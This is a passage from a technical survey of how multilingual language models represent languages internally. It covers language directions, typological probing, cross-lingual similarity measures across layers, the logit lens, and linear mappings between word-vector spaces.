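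Centring made bge-m3 slightly worse. Jang and colleagues suggest that removing dominant components can also remove meaning, but that can't explain this result. With α = 1, the value they used for bge-m3, their method moves every language's centroid onto the English one, whereas centring moves all the centroids to the origin. Both methods leave the same distances between vectors, so centring loses no information that their method keeps. Only the angles between vectors differ, and these models use those angles to rank documents.

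*LangSAE Editing* (2026) reports that suppressing autoencoder features associated with particular languages produced gains of about 21% on two multilingual collections. The gains were especially large for languages with distinct scripts, such as Chinese.

Removing language information did not help models match images with captions. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied two models that perform much worse in languages such as Swahili and Telugu than in English. They suspected that a language direction in the caption vectors was interfering. LEACE reduced a language classifier's accuracy from above 99% to between 3 and 5%, below the 7.7% expected from guessing among the 13 languages. The share of images matched with the right caption in five low-resource languages fell from 44.1 to 43.0% in MetaCLIP-2 and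 from 21.7 to 21.6% in SigLIP-2. Deleting random directions had about the same effect.

This result doesn't conflict with the gains in document search. Han and colleagues report separate scores for each language, so the captions competing for an image were presumably all in the same language. They would then share an offset, and removing it would hardly change their ranking. In a mixed-language collection, the offset affects which documents rank first.

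The two models had a different problem with low-resource captions. Han and colleagues replaced the final token's state in a Swahili caption with the state from its English translation, three layers before the end of MetaCLIP-2's text network. Correct matches rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, close to the rate for English captions. A large gain is unsurprising because the model computes the caption vector from the final token's state. But inserting the state of an unrelated English caption lowered the average for the five languages to 7.7%, while the state from a French translation raised the Swahili score to 78.7%. So the Swahili state lacked content, which moving it closer to English in general would not have supplied.

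Higher reasoning accuracy can also be misleading if the model answers in the wrong language more often. Punglia and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues, who weakened a language subspace in the middle layers and amplified it near the output to improve multilingual mathematics. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 versions of this idea on Qwen2.5 7B. The most accurate version raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of responses in the language of the problem fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

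Deleting a single direction raised this combined score to 64.2%, but this was the best of the 37 versions, so chance may account for some of the gain. Qwen2.5's accuracy also rose, by 1.8 points, when the worked examples in the prompt were in English instead of the problem's language. This, too, made the model answer in the wrong language much more often. Some of the apparent benefit of removing language may therefore come from the model switching to a language in which it is better at mathematics.

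### Is the language part really about script?

Besides directions, researchers have looked for individual neurons that respond to one language. Tang and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2024. It counts how often a neuron is active in each language, converts the counts into proportions and computes their entropy, which is low when the activity is concentrated in a few languages. The low-entropy neurons are mostly in the early and late layers, and changing their activity can switch the language a model writes in.

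Verma and colleagues used this method to select the units in their romanisation experiment. The romanised text shared few units with the original script and almost none with English, so the models did not simply treat it as English. For Hindi, even removing the accents from the Latin spelling changed most of the units. Shuffling the words in each sentence made less difference, and the overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. The units therefore seem to depend more on characters and tokens than on grammar.

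The separation persisted in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which translated romanised text reasonably well, so poor understanding of such text does not seem to explain it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) nevertheless suggests a connection between scripts, because language models seem to pass through a romanised form in their middle layers before producing text in another script. That evidence comes from the logit lens, whose readings of middle layers can be biased.

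In Llama 3.2 1B, Verma and colleagues also took the neurons selected only for Hindi in Devanagari and replaced their activity with the average for English, which made the model switch to fluent English. Doing the same with neurons selected for both spellings changed perplexity by only about 5%. They conclude that script-specific neurons determine the surface form of the text, while the shared neurons support stable generation. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because such a small change could also mean that the shared neurons matter little or behave similarly in both languages.

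Llama 3.2 1B separates Portuguese from Spanish even though they share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary, so script can't be the whole explanation. Martins and Dunn tested the same model on 70 strings that are correct in both languages, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). In most layers, their hidden states lay between the Portuguese and Spanish clusters. They were closer to the Portuguese centroid in the first layers and moved towards the Spanish one from layer 4. If each language added a fixed offset, the strings should have fallen into one cluster or the other, so the language part of a hidden state seems to vary with how strongly the words indicate a particular language.

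## Do multilingual models encode how languages differ in structure?

The part of a hidden state that identifies a text's language could be an arbitrary label, or it could encode the language's structure, for instance with a direction that separates languages that put verbs before their objects from languages that put them after. Models tend to place similar languages close together. Showing that they encode a particular structural property is harder, because related languages resemble each other in many ways at once.

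Linguistic typology is the classification of languages by their structure. One feature it uses is the order of verb and object. The verb comes first in the English "read a book" and last in the Japanese *hon o yomu*. Another is the position of adjectives, which come before the noun in "red wine" and after it in the French *vin rouge*. A third is whether nouns have case endings. Some features tend to occur together. For example, languages that put the verb last usually have postpositions, as in *Tōkyō ni* ("to Tokyo"), instead of prepositions.

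### What the databases contain

The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) covers 192 features and 2,679 languages, but few languages have a value for every feature. Some gaps are deliberate, because each chapter is meant to cover a balanced sample of language families and regions. URIEL, the database behind lang2vec, combines WALS with other sources and converts them into yes-or-no features: 103 for syntax, 28 for phonology and 158 for the sounds a language uses.

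Researchers often fill gaps in URIEL by averaging the values of a language's nearest neighbours in location and ancestry. A missing value for Galician might then come largely from Portuguese and Spanish. A probe that predicts such a value correctly may only have detected which languages are Galician's neighbours.

The recorded values have problems too. Östling and Kurfalı (2023), in *Language Embeddings Sometimes Contain Typological Generalizations*, point out that URIEL lists German as having both orders of verb and object, because WALS gives it no dominant order. They also found that URIEL wrongly gives Serbian postpositions. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) cites arguments for replacing categories with continuous measures, such as how often the object comes first. According to *Modality Matching Matters* (2025), distances computed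 from URIEL also treat "subject-object-verb" and "subject-verb-object" as independent features, so one difference in word order counts more than once.

### Predicting features from language vectors and sentences

Early multilingual models often learned a separate vector for each language along with their other weights. Östling and Tiedemann (2016), in *Continuous multilinguality with language vectors*, trained a network to predict the next character in Bible translations in 990 languages. When they clustered the vectors, the Germanic languages formed a tree close to the one historical linguists accept, though the vectors captured more remote relationships less well. Points between vectors were also meaningful, as one about halfway between Modern and Middle English gave the best predictions for the King James Bible of 1611.

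Malaviya, Neubig and Littell (2017), in *Learning Language Representations for Typology Prediction*, used probing instead of clustering. They trained a model to translate 1,017 languages into English, then combined each language's vector with the average of the network's internal states for that language. A linear classifier used the result to predict URIEL features. In some tests, it also received the feature values of three neighbouring languages.

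| Information available | Syntax | Phonology | Sound inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, always the most common value | 69.9% | 77.9% | 85.2% |
| Translation model | 77.1% | 85.8% | 90.1% |
| Neighbouring languages | 83.1% | 86.6% | 90.7% |
| Both | 86.3% | 89.0% | 91.0% |

The neighbours alone were more useful than the model alone. The phonology result is also suspicious, since the model received only written text. Malaviya and colleagues noticed that many of the sounds it helped to predict, such as uvular consonants, are concentrated in particular regions. They suggest that the model had found regional clusters through syntax, and that these clusters also helped to predict the sounds.

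In *From Phonology to Syntax*, Bjerva and Augenstein (2018) fine-tuned Östling and Tiedemann's vectors on pronunciation, word inflection and part-of-speech tagging. They concluded that the vectors contained features of phonology, morphology and syntax. For each feature, they tested on the largest language family and trained on the others, but they did not control for contact between neighbouring languages.

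mBERT has no language vectors, so Choenni and Shutova (2020), in *What does it mean to be language-agnostic?*, probed sentence representations instead. They gave each of 10,000 sentences per language the WALS value of its language, and trained a small network on seven languages. They tested it on a close relative of each, such as Ukrainian for Russian and Marathi for Hindi. For mBERT, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 1.0 on the order of object and verb and 0.999 on the order of adjective and noun. Encoders with random weights scored 0.46 and 0.42. On the order of subject and verb, mBERT did no better than a random encoder.

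The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the classifier could have relied only on resemblances between languages. Marathi was the only test language that puts the object before the verb, and it resembles Hindi. Spanish and French were the only ones that usually put the adjective after the noun, and they resemble Portuguese and Italian. Choenni and Shutova reply that the classifier sometimes succeeded when a language's closest relative in training had a different value for the feature. These cases are better evidence, but with 25 features and four models, some would occur by chance.

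### Holding out whole families

A probe may therefore recognise a language's family rather than the feature itself. Suppose a model's language vectors encoded only family membership, with one coordinate for each of four families. The verb comes before the object in Spanish and French (Romance) and in Swahili and Zulu (Bantu), but after it in Turkish and Kazakh (Turkic) and in Tamil and Telugu (Dravidian).

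A classifier trained on Spanish, Swahili, Turkish and Tamil would get the other four languages right, although the vectors don't represent word order. If the researcher trains on the three non-Dravidian families and tests on Tamil and Telugu, the Dravidian coordinate is zero in every training example, so the classifier has no basis for a prediction. It would have one if the vectors also had a coordinate for word order.

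| The vectors contain | Accuracy on relatives of the training languages | Accuracy on a held-out family |
|---|---|---|
| Family only | 100% | 50% (guessing) |
| Family and word order | 100% | 100% |

Östling and Kurfalı ran a strict version of this test with Bible translations in 1,295 languages. For each test language, they excluded from the training data its whole family, every language from the same large region of the world, and any language that might have influenced it from further away. They also trained on only one language per family at a time, because two large families that happened to share a feature and have similar representations in the model could otherwise produce a high score.

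Östling and Kurfalı applied the strict test, which keeps related languages out of the training data, to vectors from Malaviya and colleagues and from Östling and Tiedemann. None reached an F1 score of 0.7 on any feature, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and most results were consistent with random labels. Östling and Kurfalı also built vectors using only the similarity of languages' vocabularies. These scored much higher on word order with ordinary cross-validation, which allows related languages in the training data, than in the strict test. The character-based models showed a similar difference.

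One new model passed, predicting the next word in a space where translations have similar vectors, so the language vector mainly had to supply the word order. A classifier scored about 0.90 on the order of object and verb and 0.87 on prepositions versus postpositions. It scored only 0.64 on the position of adjectives, while a method that counted word orders directly in the same Bibles scored 0.85.

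Even when a classifier is tested on a language family excluded from its training, it can mistake one feature for another that correlates with it. Two of the models were trained only to turn one form of a word into another, without any sentences, yet the classifier predicted the order of object and verb from their vectors with a score of about 0.7. It had apparently detected whether a language uses prefixes or suffixes, which correlates with word order.

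The negative results call for some caution because training on one language per family leaves few examples, about 61 on average for the order of numeral and noun. Using labels estimated from the Bible text raised that average to 101 and the new model's score from 0.68 to 0.76. A faintly encoded feature could easily go undetected. Still, the successful model was tested under the same restrictions, so the older vectors can't have encoded verb-object order nearly as clearly as that model did.

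### Comparing distances between languages

The other approach skips the classifier. It measures how far apart languages are inside a model and compares these distances with typological ones. Rama, Beinborn and Eger (2020), in *Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological Signals*, fed mBERT single words for up to 1,016 concepts, with two word lists covering 54 and about 100 languages. They averaged the cosine distance between translations and regressed it on five other distances:

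distance in mBERT = c + α · ancestry + β · geography + γ · structure + η · phonology + λ · sound inventory

Of the three predictors with a significant effect, ancestry was the strongest and structure the weakest. Rama and colleagues had not expected structure to matter at all, because isolated words reveal little about grammar. The more recent *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), a study of 81 languages, also found a strong link between ancestry and word meanings. More distantly related languages had less similar patterns of meaning in both mBERT and XLM-R, even after accounting for geography.

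Xu, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT*, designed a distance specifically for syntax and applied it to 24 languages. Much as Chi and colleagues had done for their plot, they took Universal Dependencies treebanks and subtracted each word's hidden state from that of the word it depends on. In layer 7, a linear classifier could identify the grammatical relation from this difference with 71% accuracy in Vietnamese and up to 92.5% in Portuguese. Each language thus becomes a cloud of vectors with labels such as "subject" and "object". Xu and colleagues compared two clouds by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one onto the other. The cost of matching a point with vector x and label y to one with vector x′ and label y′ depends on

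√(‖x − x′‖² + D(y, y′)²)

where D is the distance between all the vectors with the first label in one language and all those with the second label in the other. If English and Spanish objects occupy similar regions, matching them is cheap.

To check the result, Xu and colleagues compared the distances between languages in mBERT with published distances based on formal grammar, which describes each language by a list of yes-or-no parameters. The published distances covered 19 of the languages. The rank correlation was 0.80 at layer 7, but it was already 0.72 for the input vectors and 0.68 for a copy of mBERT without its trained weights. Pretraining therefore accounts for only part of the correlation. The input vectors include each word's position in the sentence, which could reveal word order, and the treebanks differ in how often each relation occurs.

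The layer 7 distance had a clearer advantage over the baselines in predicting transfer. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT as a parser in one language and measured how much its score dropped in another. The drop correlated strongly with the layer 7 distance, and less strongly with distances from the input vectors (0.51) and the untrained copy (0.45). Fine-tuning brought most languages closer to the source language, roughly in proportion to how close they had been before. It also distorted the distances between other languages. After fine-tuning on Polish, the distances from English no longer correlated significantly with the original ones.

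Finally, they trained a regression model to predict the distance between languages in mBERT from differences in 116 WALS features. It explained 85% of the variance in cross-validation, and word-order features mattered most. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the actual distances, compared with 0.68 for URIEL's syntactic distance, so weighting the features helps. But if the cross-validation divided pairs of languages at random, most test pairs would consist of languages that also appeared in training pairs. Some features also had values for only 11 of the 23 languages in the regression.

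Xu and colleagues used the predictions to rank source languages for five new target languages. These rankings scored 0.77 out of 1, slightly above the 0.72 for URIEL's syntactic distance, but five targets are too few to establish a difference that small. Unweighted typological distances can do much worse. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026), lang2vec and shared character sequences were both weak predictors of transfer, and lang2vec was the weaker of the two.

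Language family is still a confound here. Thirteen of the 19 languages in the comparison with formal grammar are Indo-European, and clustering by the distance in mBERT mostly reproduced the families. Latvian did not group as its ancestry would suggest, and its grammar has some similarities to Finno-Ugric languages such as Estonian. A model that encodes structure should separate such a language from its relatives. However, mBERT also represented Latvian's grammatical relations less clearly than those of most other languages, which could also explain the separation.

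### Larger decoder models

Recent work on decoders has not matched the controls used by Östling and Kurfalı. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) computed a vector for each of 19 languages from layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, using translations of the same sentences. Hindi and Urdu were closest, with a cosine distance of 0.024, despite their different scripts. Basque and Turkish, which are unrelated but both put the verb last and mark case, also paired together, at 0.136. Japanese paired with Chinese, at 0.146. These two languages order verb and object differently but share characters. Relatedness, structure and script all seem to contribute, and clustering can't separate their effects.

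Verma and colleagues tested individual units in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. They used each unit's average activity in a language to predict lang2vec features in other languages. Units that responded to a language in both its usual script and Latin letters predicted the features best, so typological information is not simply a by-product of script. Language family could be predicted from the early layers, and phonology mainly from the deepest ones.

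But Verma and colleagues held out individual languages rather than whole language families, so a unit that responds to Slavic languages could appear to encode any feature common among them. They also kept the best score within each category of features, which favours categories with more features and makes it risky to compare phonology with syntax.

Asking a model about grammar is a different test from probing its representations. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026), three models scored low, but well above chance, on questions about 192 WALS features. Speakers can use the right word order without being able to describe it, and the same may be true of models.

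### Why differences are compatible with sharing

Östling and Kurfalı point out that a model could give each language an arbitrary label and use it to activate a separate grammar. A word-order classifier would then fail on language families absent from its training data. Their successful model instead placed unrelated languages with the same word order on the same side of a boundary, so languages can share a direction for word order while differing in their position along it.

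Choenni and Shutova (2020), in *Cross-neutralising*, tested whether mBERT and XLM-R share their encoding of typological features across languages. When they subtracted a language's own centroid (its mean representation) from its sentence representations, their typology probes fell to chance. They then subtracted the Spanish centroid from the other languages. For mBERT, the probe's score for subject, object and verb order fell by 0.73 on average in languages with the same order as Spanish, and did not change in languages with a different order. They conclude that the models encode typological features jointly across languages.

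The experiment adds less to the original probing result than it appears to. In a linear probe, subtracting the same vector from every state shifts every score equally. If the Spanish centroid pushes the score towards "verb before object", removing it can cause errors only in languages with that order. Choenni and Shutova's probe was not quite linear, but any single probe that works in all these languages would produce much the same pattern. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the probe works by detecting word order or by identifying groups of related languages.

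Structural differences between languages also lie outside the centroids. The distances that Xu and colleagues measured follow differences in grammar, and centring would not change these distances, just as it would not affect the structural probe. Such differences in grammar can exist even between languages whose grammatical relations are similar enough for a syntax probe to transfer.

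## At which layers do different languages look most alike?

Different languages usually look most alike in a model's middle layers, because the early layers start from language-specific tokens and the last layers have to predict such tokens. For mBERT, though, one team found that languages diverge with depth and another found that they converge, mostly because the teams measured similarity differently.

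### How to compare two languages at a layer

All the measures start with a set of sentences and their translations. The researcher runs both through the model and turns each sentence into one vector per layer, a step called pooling. Mean pooling averages the states of all the sentence's tokens, and the main alternative uses the state of a single token. The English vectors form the rows of a matrix X, and the vectors of their translations form the rows of Y, in the same order.

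Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) centres both matrices, which removes any distance between the language centroids. It then finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible across sentences. It repeats this step to find more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and averages the correlations.

Two variants of CCA are meant to keep unimportant directions from affecting the average. SVCCA (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first discards the directions with the least variation, usually keeping enough to cover 99% of the total variation, and then runs CCA on the directions that remain. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, 2018) introduced PWCCA, which takes a weighted average in which a correlation counts for more if its direction accounts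 for more of the original states.

Plain CCA ignores any rotation or stretching of the space. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that any measure that ignores both gives all representations the same score when the vectors have at least as many numbers as there are sentences. The smallest Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers per vector, while the FLORES test set has 1,012 sentences, so plain CCA would find perfect similarity between any two languages.

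Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Its linear form, again with centred matrices, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This amounts to making a table of the dot products between all the English sentences, making another for their translations, and comparing the two. The score is high if sentences that are close together in English have translations that are close together too. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale but not uneven stretching. In the two-dimensional example of singular and plural nouns, it equals 1 for all three arrangements of the Spanish nouns, including the one where the English probe performs at chance. A high CKA therefore means only that two languages' states have the same shape.

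Libovický and colleagues used translation retrieval, a simpler method that matches each sentence to the one with the nearest vector in the other language. The match is correct if no other sentence is closer than the translation, however far away the translation is. Random guessing among 10,000 sentences would be right 0.01% of the time.

CKA has no such obvious floor. For random noise, with n sentences and p numbers in each hidden state, CKA would be about p/(n + p), or 0.43 for 1,000 sentences and mBERT's 768 numbers. Real hidden states aren't random noise, so the best way to find the floor is to shuffle the sentences in one language and compute the score again. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, which compares separately trained models, reports a shuffled score beside every matched one. *ContraSim* (2023) uses the same idea to test the measures themselves, checking whether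 they score a batch of translations above ten random batches.

Shuffling doesn't remove every confound. A sentence and its translation also tend to have similar lengths and contain the same names and numbers, so a matched score can be higher than a shuffled one even if the model has captured little of the meaning.

### The dispute over mBERT

Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, gave mBERT 15,000 examples from XNLI, a multilingual test of natural language inference. They used 14 of XNLI's languages and machine-translated the examples into 14 more. They then used PWCCA to compare mBERT's states across languages at the marker that opens every input. Similarity was highest in the first layers and fell steadily until the last, where it rose sharply. Fine-tuning the model on XNLI did not change this pattern.

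Singh and colleagues clustered the languages by similarity at layer 6 and got a tree close to the one historical linguists accept. They concluded that mBERT divides its space by language instead of building an interlingua, and that the division becomes finer with depth. But a family tree depends only on relative similarity, and German can be closer to Dutch than to Turkish at every layer while all three become more alike.

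Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *First Align, then Predict*. They reset two of mBERT's twelve layers at a time to random weights, fine-tuned the model on one language, and tested it on that language and 16 others. The table shows how many points lower the model scored after resetting each pair of layers when they fine-tuned on English.

| Layers reset | Parsing, English | Parsing, other languages | Named entities, English | Named entities, other languages |
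|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | −1.0 | −15.8 | −2.7 | −8.3 |
| 3–4 | −0.7 | −6.5 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| 5–6 | −0.9 | −3.4 | −1.4 | −3.1 |
| 7–8 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 9–10 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 11–12 | −0.1 | +1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Resetting the first layers did little damage in English but a lot in other languages, while resetting the last four layers had little effect in either case. Unfamiliar kinds of text can't explain this difference. In a separate parsing test, resetting the first two layers lowered the score by only 0.9 points on English literature, which was an unfamiliar kind of text, but by 5.8 points on French translations of the ordinary English test sentences.

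The experiment alone shows only that the lower layers contain something that English training data cannot rebuild, which could simply be the meanings of Russian or Arabic words. To test whether these layers also represent different languages similarly, Muller and colleagues used CKA to compare mean-pooled representations of translations. The similarity between English and Russian rose to 78% at layer 5 and then fell, and the other languages followed the same trend. Resetting the lower layers reduced both similarity and transfer. Languages more similar to the source also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.76 in parsing, 0.75 in tagging and 0.47 for named entities. Muller and colleagues describe mBERT as a multilingual encoder that aligns languages, followed by a predictor that works the same way for all of them.

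Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, reran the comparison on a single dataset of 10,000 sentences in English and each of five other languages. They tried both kinds of pooling with three similarity measures. The table shows how similarity changes from the first layers upward.

| Pooling | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | Falls | Rises | Rises |
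| Mean of all tokens | Rises slightly | Rises | Rises |

Only the combination that Singh and colleagues used produced divergence. The opening marker was also a poor summary of a sentence. In the first five layers, its states for a sentence and its translation had a cosine similarity close to 1, but so did its states for unrelated sentences, and retrieval from the marker was almost always wrong. That makes sense, because the marker is the same token in every input and picks up information about the sentence only gradually. Retrieval from the marker improved in later layers but was still about 30 percentage points less accurate than retrieval with mean pooling.

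Del and Fishel recommend mean pooling with SVCCA or CKA, partly because the results agree with studies of how well mBERT transfers. Choosing a measure for that reason and then citing its results as evidence of convergence would be circular, but the retrieval test independently supports mean pooling.

They then compared all 378 pairs among 28 languages. Most followed the same pattern, and in XLM-R similarity peaked at layer 7. Hindi and Urdu had low similarity to every other language, and Swahili and Thai may have too. The result for Hindi is suspicious because Libovický and colleagues used XLM-R to match translations among six languages, including Hindi, and were right 88% of the time on average. The average could not have been that high if all five of the 15 pairs that include Hindi had failed. Wrongly paired sentences in the Hindi data would also make CKA low.

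### Do models work in English?

In decoder models, the logit lens offers another way to compare layers, by applying the unembedding before the last layer. The unembedding scores each token by the dot product of a hidden state h with the token's output vector u, and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token ∝ exp(u · h)

Wendler and colleagues used the lens on prompts that had one obvious next word. In some, Llama 2 saw four words with their Chinese translations and had to translate a fifth. In others, it had to repeat a word or fill a gap. Each of the 139 Chinese words was a single token with a single-token English equivalent, so the researchers could compare the two directly.

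When the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, translated into Chinese, the lens gave almost the same probability to every token in the vocabulary up to layer 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, it gave the English word a higher probability than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. One reading is that the model translates the input into English, works out the answer and translates it back. Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model works in a concept space that lies closer to English.

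They support this second reading by measuring how closely a state lines up with the output vectors of tokens in general. Until layer 70, this alignment was only about 20% of the alignment among the output vectors themselves. It rose to 30% as the Chinese word took over. Most of a middle-layer state therefore points in directions that the lens cannot detect. The exponential in the formula also exaggerates small differences. If the English word's score is 3 points higher than the Chinese word's, the lens assigns it 20 times the probability.

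The repetition task gives mixed evidence of a detour through English. Copying a word requires no translation, yet the English equivalent still appeared first when the word was German, French or Russian. For Chinese, the probabilities of the two words rose together. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains the difference, since all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. English may appear first partly because the target word has no token of its own.

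Models trained on other languages make a fixed detour through English unlikely. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared three models of 13 billion parameters on 166 words and phrases:

- Llama 2, with 0.1% Japanese in its training text, passed through English when it produced Japanese.
- Swallow, which is Llama 2 with further training on text that was 90% Japanese, gave noticeable probability to both languages in its middle layers.
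- LLM-jp, trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese, showed almost no English when it repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese.

When LLM-jp produced French, its middle layers favoured English over Japanese, and when it produced Chinese, they favoured Japanese. The Chinese result may partly reflect shared characters. Zhong and colleagues chose words that are written differently in Chinese and Japanese, but in their example, "principle", the first of the two characters is the same. Swallow was also an exception to this pattern when translating between French and Chinese, because its middle layers showed more Japanese when the output was French than when it was Chinese.

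They also asked questions whose answers depend on culture, such as the month the Japanese school year starts. The answers that first appeared in the middle layers were typical of the culture of the model's dominant language. Because the answer itself changed, this would be better evidence than word choice that the model works in that language, but the set of questions was small.

Schut and colleagues applied the logit lens to whole sentences rather than single words. They had four models generate 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 41% of words in Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual of the models, and 71% in Gemma 2 27B, the least multilingual. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama 3.1 70B they rarely appeared for words such as "and" and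 "the". A model that composed an English sentence first would need those words too, so the result fits better with the models representing concepts close to English words than with literal translation.

Schut and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models make their main decisions in a space closest to English. Their strongest evidence is that English steering vectors work better than those from other languages. A simpler explanation might be that these models process English text better, so English examples give a cleaner estimate of a shared direction. Either way, English has a special role in these models, though Bayazit and colleagues found that the lens overstates it.

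### Thirty-one languages in newer models

*Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (Del and Fishel, 2022) tested whether the rise and fall extends beyond mBERT, using average neuron-wise correlation (ANC). ANC correlates each neuron's activity on English sentences with its activity on their translations, then averages the absolute values over all neurons. This works only within one model, where neuron 5 is the same unit for English and French. Similarity rose and then fell across the layers in four sizes of XLM-R, up to 10.7 billion parameters, and in five sizes of XGLM, a decoder.

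An average can hide large differences between languages. In *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) ran FLORES sentences in 31 languages through Aya Expanse 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. ANC was high between languages with plenty of training text and lower for pairs that included one of the 13 low-resource languages. It was also higher within a language family or region than across families or regions. Resource level, family and region overlap in this sample, so the comparison can't show which matters most.

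Wilie and colleagues also plotted the states of Aya Expanse in two dimensions. In the first and last layers, the languages formed clusters with little overlap. In the middle layer, English and Russian overlapped with Indonesian, and Chinese overlapped with French, but some languages stayed apart. They conclude that models have a core region shared mainly by high-resource languages, and that other languages are only partly aligned to it.

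To measure this without a plot, they devised interlingual local overlap (ILO), which looks at each vector's nearest neighbours. A language's bridge score B is the share of its vectors whose neighbours include enough other languages, usually three among the nearest five. Its reachability R is the share of the other languages that occur at least once among all those neighbours. Then

ILO = 2BR / (B + R)

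so a language needs both to score well. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems in one language lowered ILO, starting in the early layers, and made the models worse in other languages. Freezing the early layers preserved the overlap and improved transfer, which agrees with what Muller and colleagues found when they reset the lower layers of mBERT.

### What does the rise and fall establish?

The rise in similarity is good evidence that models bring translations closer together after the first layers, because it appears with several measures and in both encoders and decoders. The fall towards the end is less informative, because a model predicting the next French token needs a state that favours French tokens, however it computed what to write. The exact position of the peak depends on the model, the sentences and the measure.

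A more serious objection is that a few directions with very high variance can determine the score. Suppose hidden states have 100 independent directions, one with a variance of 100 and the rest with a variance of 1. If translations match perfectly along the 99 ordinary directions but are unrelated along the high-variance one, CKA is 99 / (100² + 99), or about 0.01, whereas in the reverse case it is 0.99.

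Del and Fishel may have seen something like the first case. They trained three versions of XLM-R on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian that differed only in how they normalise their states. After fine-tuning on English inference, all three scored 72% in French. In one version, CKA between languages dropped to about zero from layer 6 onwards, and it did so again when they retrained that version. Yet retrieval in those layers still found the right French sentence among 10,000 more than half the time, and SVCCA and PWCCA scores were 0.5 to 0.8.

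Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested the problem on 21 decoders from five families. They compared each similarity score with the model's average accuracy in other languages after fine-tuning on English, across five tasks. Here are five of the models:

| Model | CKA | ANC | ILO | Accuracy in other languages |
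|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM 4.5B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

OPT was trained mostly on English text and transfers poorly, but its CKA is only slightly lower than Qwen3's. Across all 21 models, the correlation with transfer was 0.14 for CKA, 0.84 for ANC and 0.90 for ILO. ILO was also the only measure that predicted which models within a family would transfer better. Holmström and colleagues suggest that CKA is inflated because all the states point in roughly the same direction. A few dominant directions could inflate it, but a shared offset can't, since CKA subtracts the mean.

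In the middle layers of BLOOM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, two dominant directions could account for 98% of the variance. A probe restricted to the dominant directions identified the language no better than chance, while a probe on all the remaining directions was 96 to 99% accurate. A researcher who kept only the dominant directions would wrongly conclude that these layers contain no information about language.

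ILO avoids this problem by using the whole state, but it measures only which languages a vector's neighbours come from, not whether they mean the same thing. A comma surrounded by commas from other languages would therefore raise the score as much as a noun surrounded by its translations.

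## Can the spaces of separately trained models be mapped onto each other?

A rotation is often enough to map one model's space onto another's, even if the models learned different languages from unrelated text. Shared weights alone could explain why languages look alike inside a multilingual model, but they can't explain similarities between separately trained models. Those models start from different random weights, so the third number in an English model's vector has nothing to do with the third number in a Spanish model's.

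### A linear map between word vectors

*Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (Mikolov, Le and Sutskever, 2013) compared static word vectors in English and Spanish. A small network learns such vectors by predicting words from their neighbours, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. After the researchers rotated plots of the vectors by hand, the numbers from one to five formed much the same pattern in both languages.

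They translated the 5,000 most frequent words of one language with Google Translate and looked for a matrix W that carries each word's vector x to the vector z of its translation, by minimising

Σ ‖Wx_i − z_i‖²

To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and chose the word with the nearest vector in the other language. On the next 1,000 words, the first choice was right for 33% of English words translated into Spanish and 27% into Czech. Choosing the word with the most similar spelling was right for 13% in Spanish and 5% in Czech. With billions of words of news text, the Spanish figure rose to 53%, but English to Vietnamese reached only 10%. These scores somewhat understate accuracy because synonyms were counted as errors. For the Spanish *imperio* ("empire"), the top three choices were "dictatorship", "imperialism" and "tyranny".

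### The best rotation

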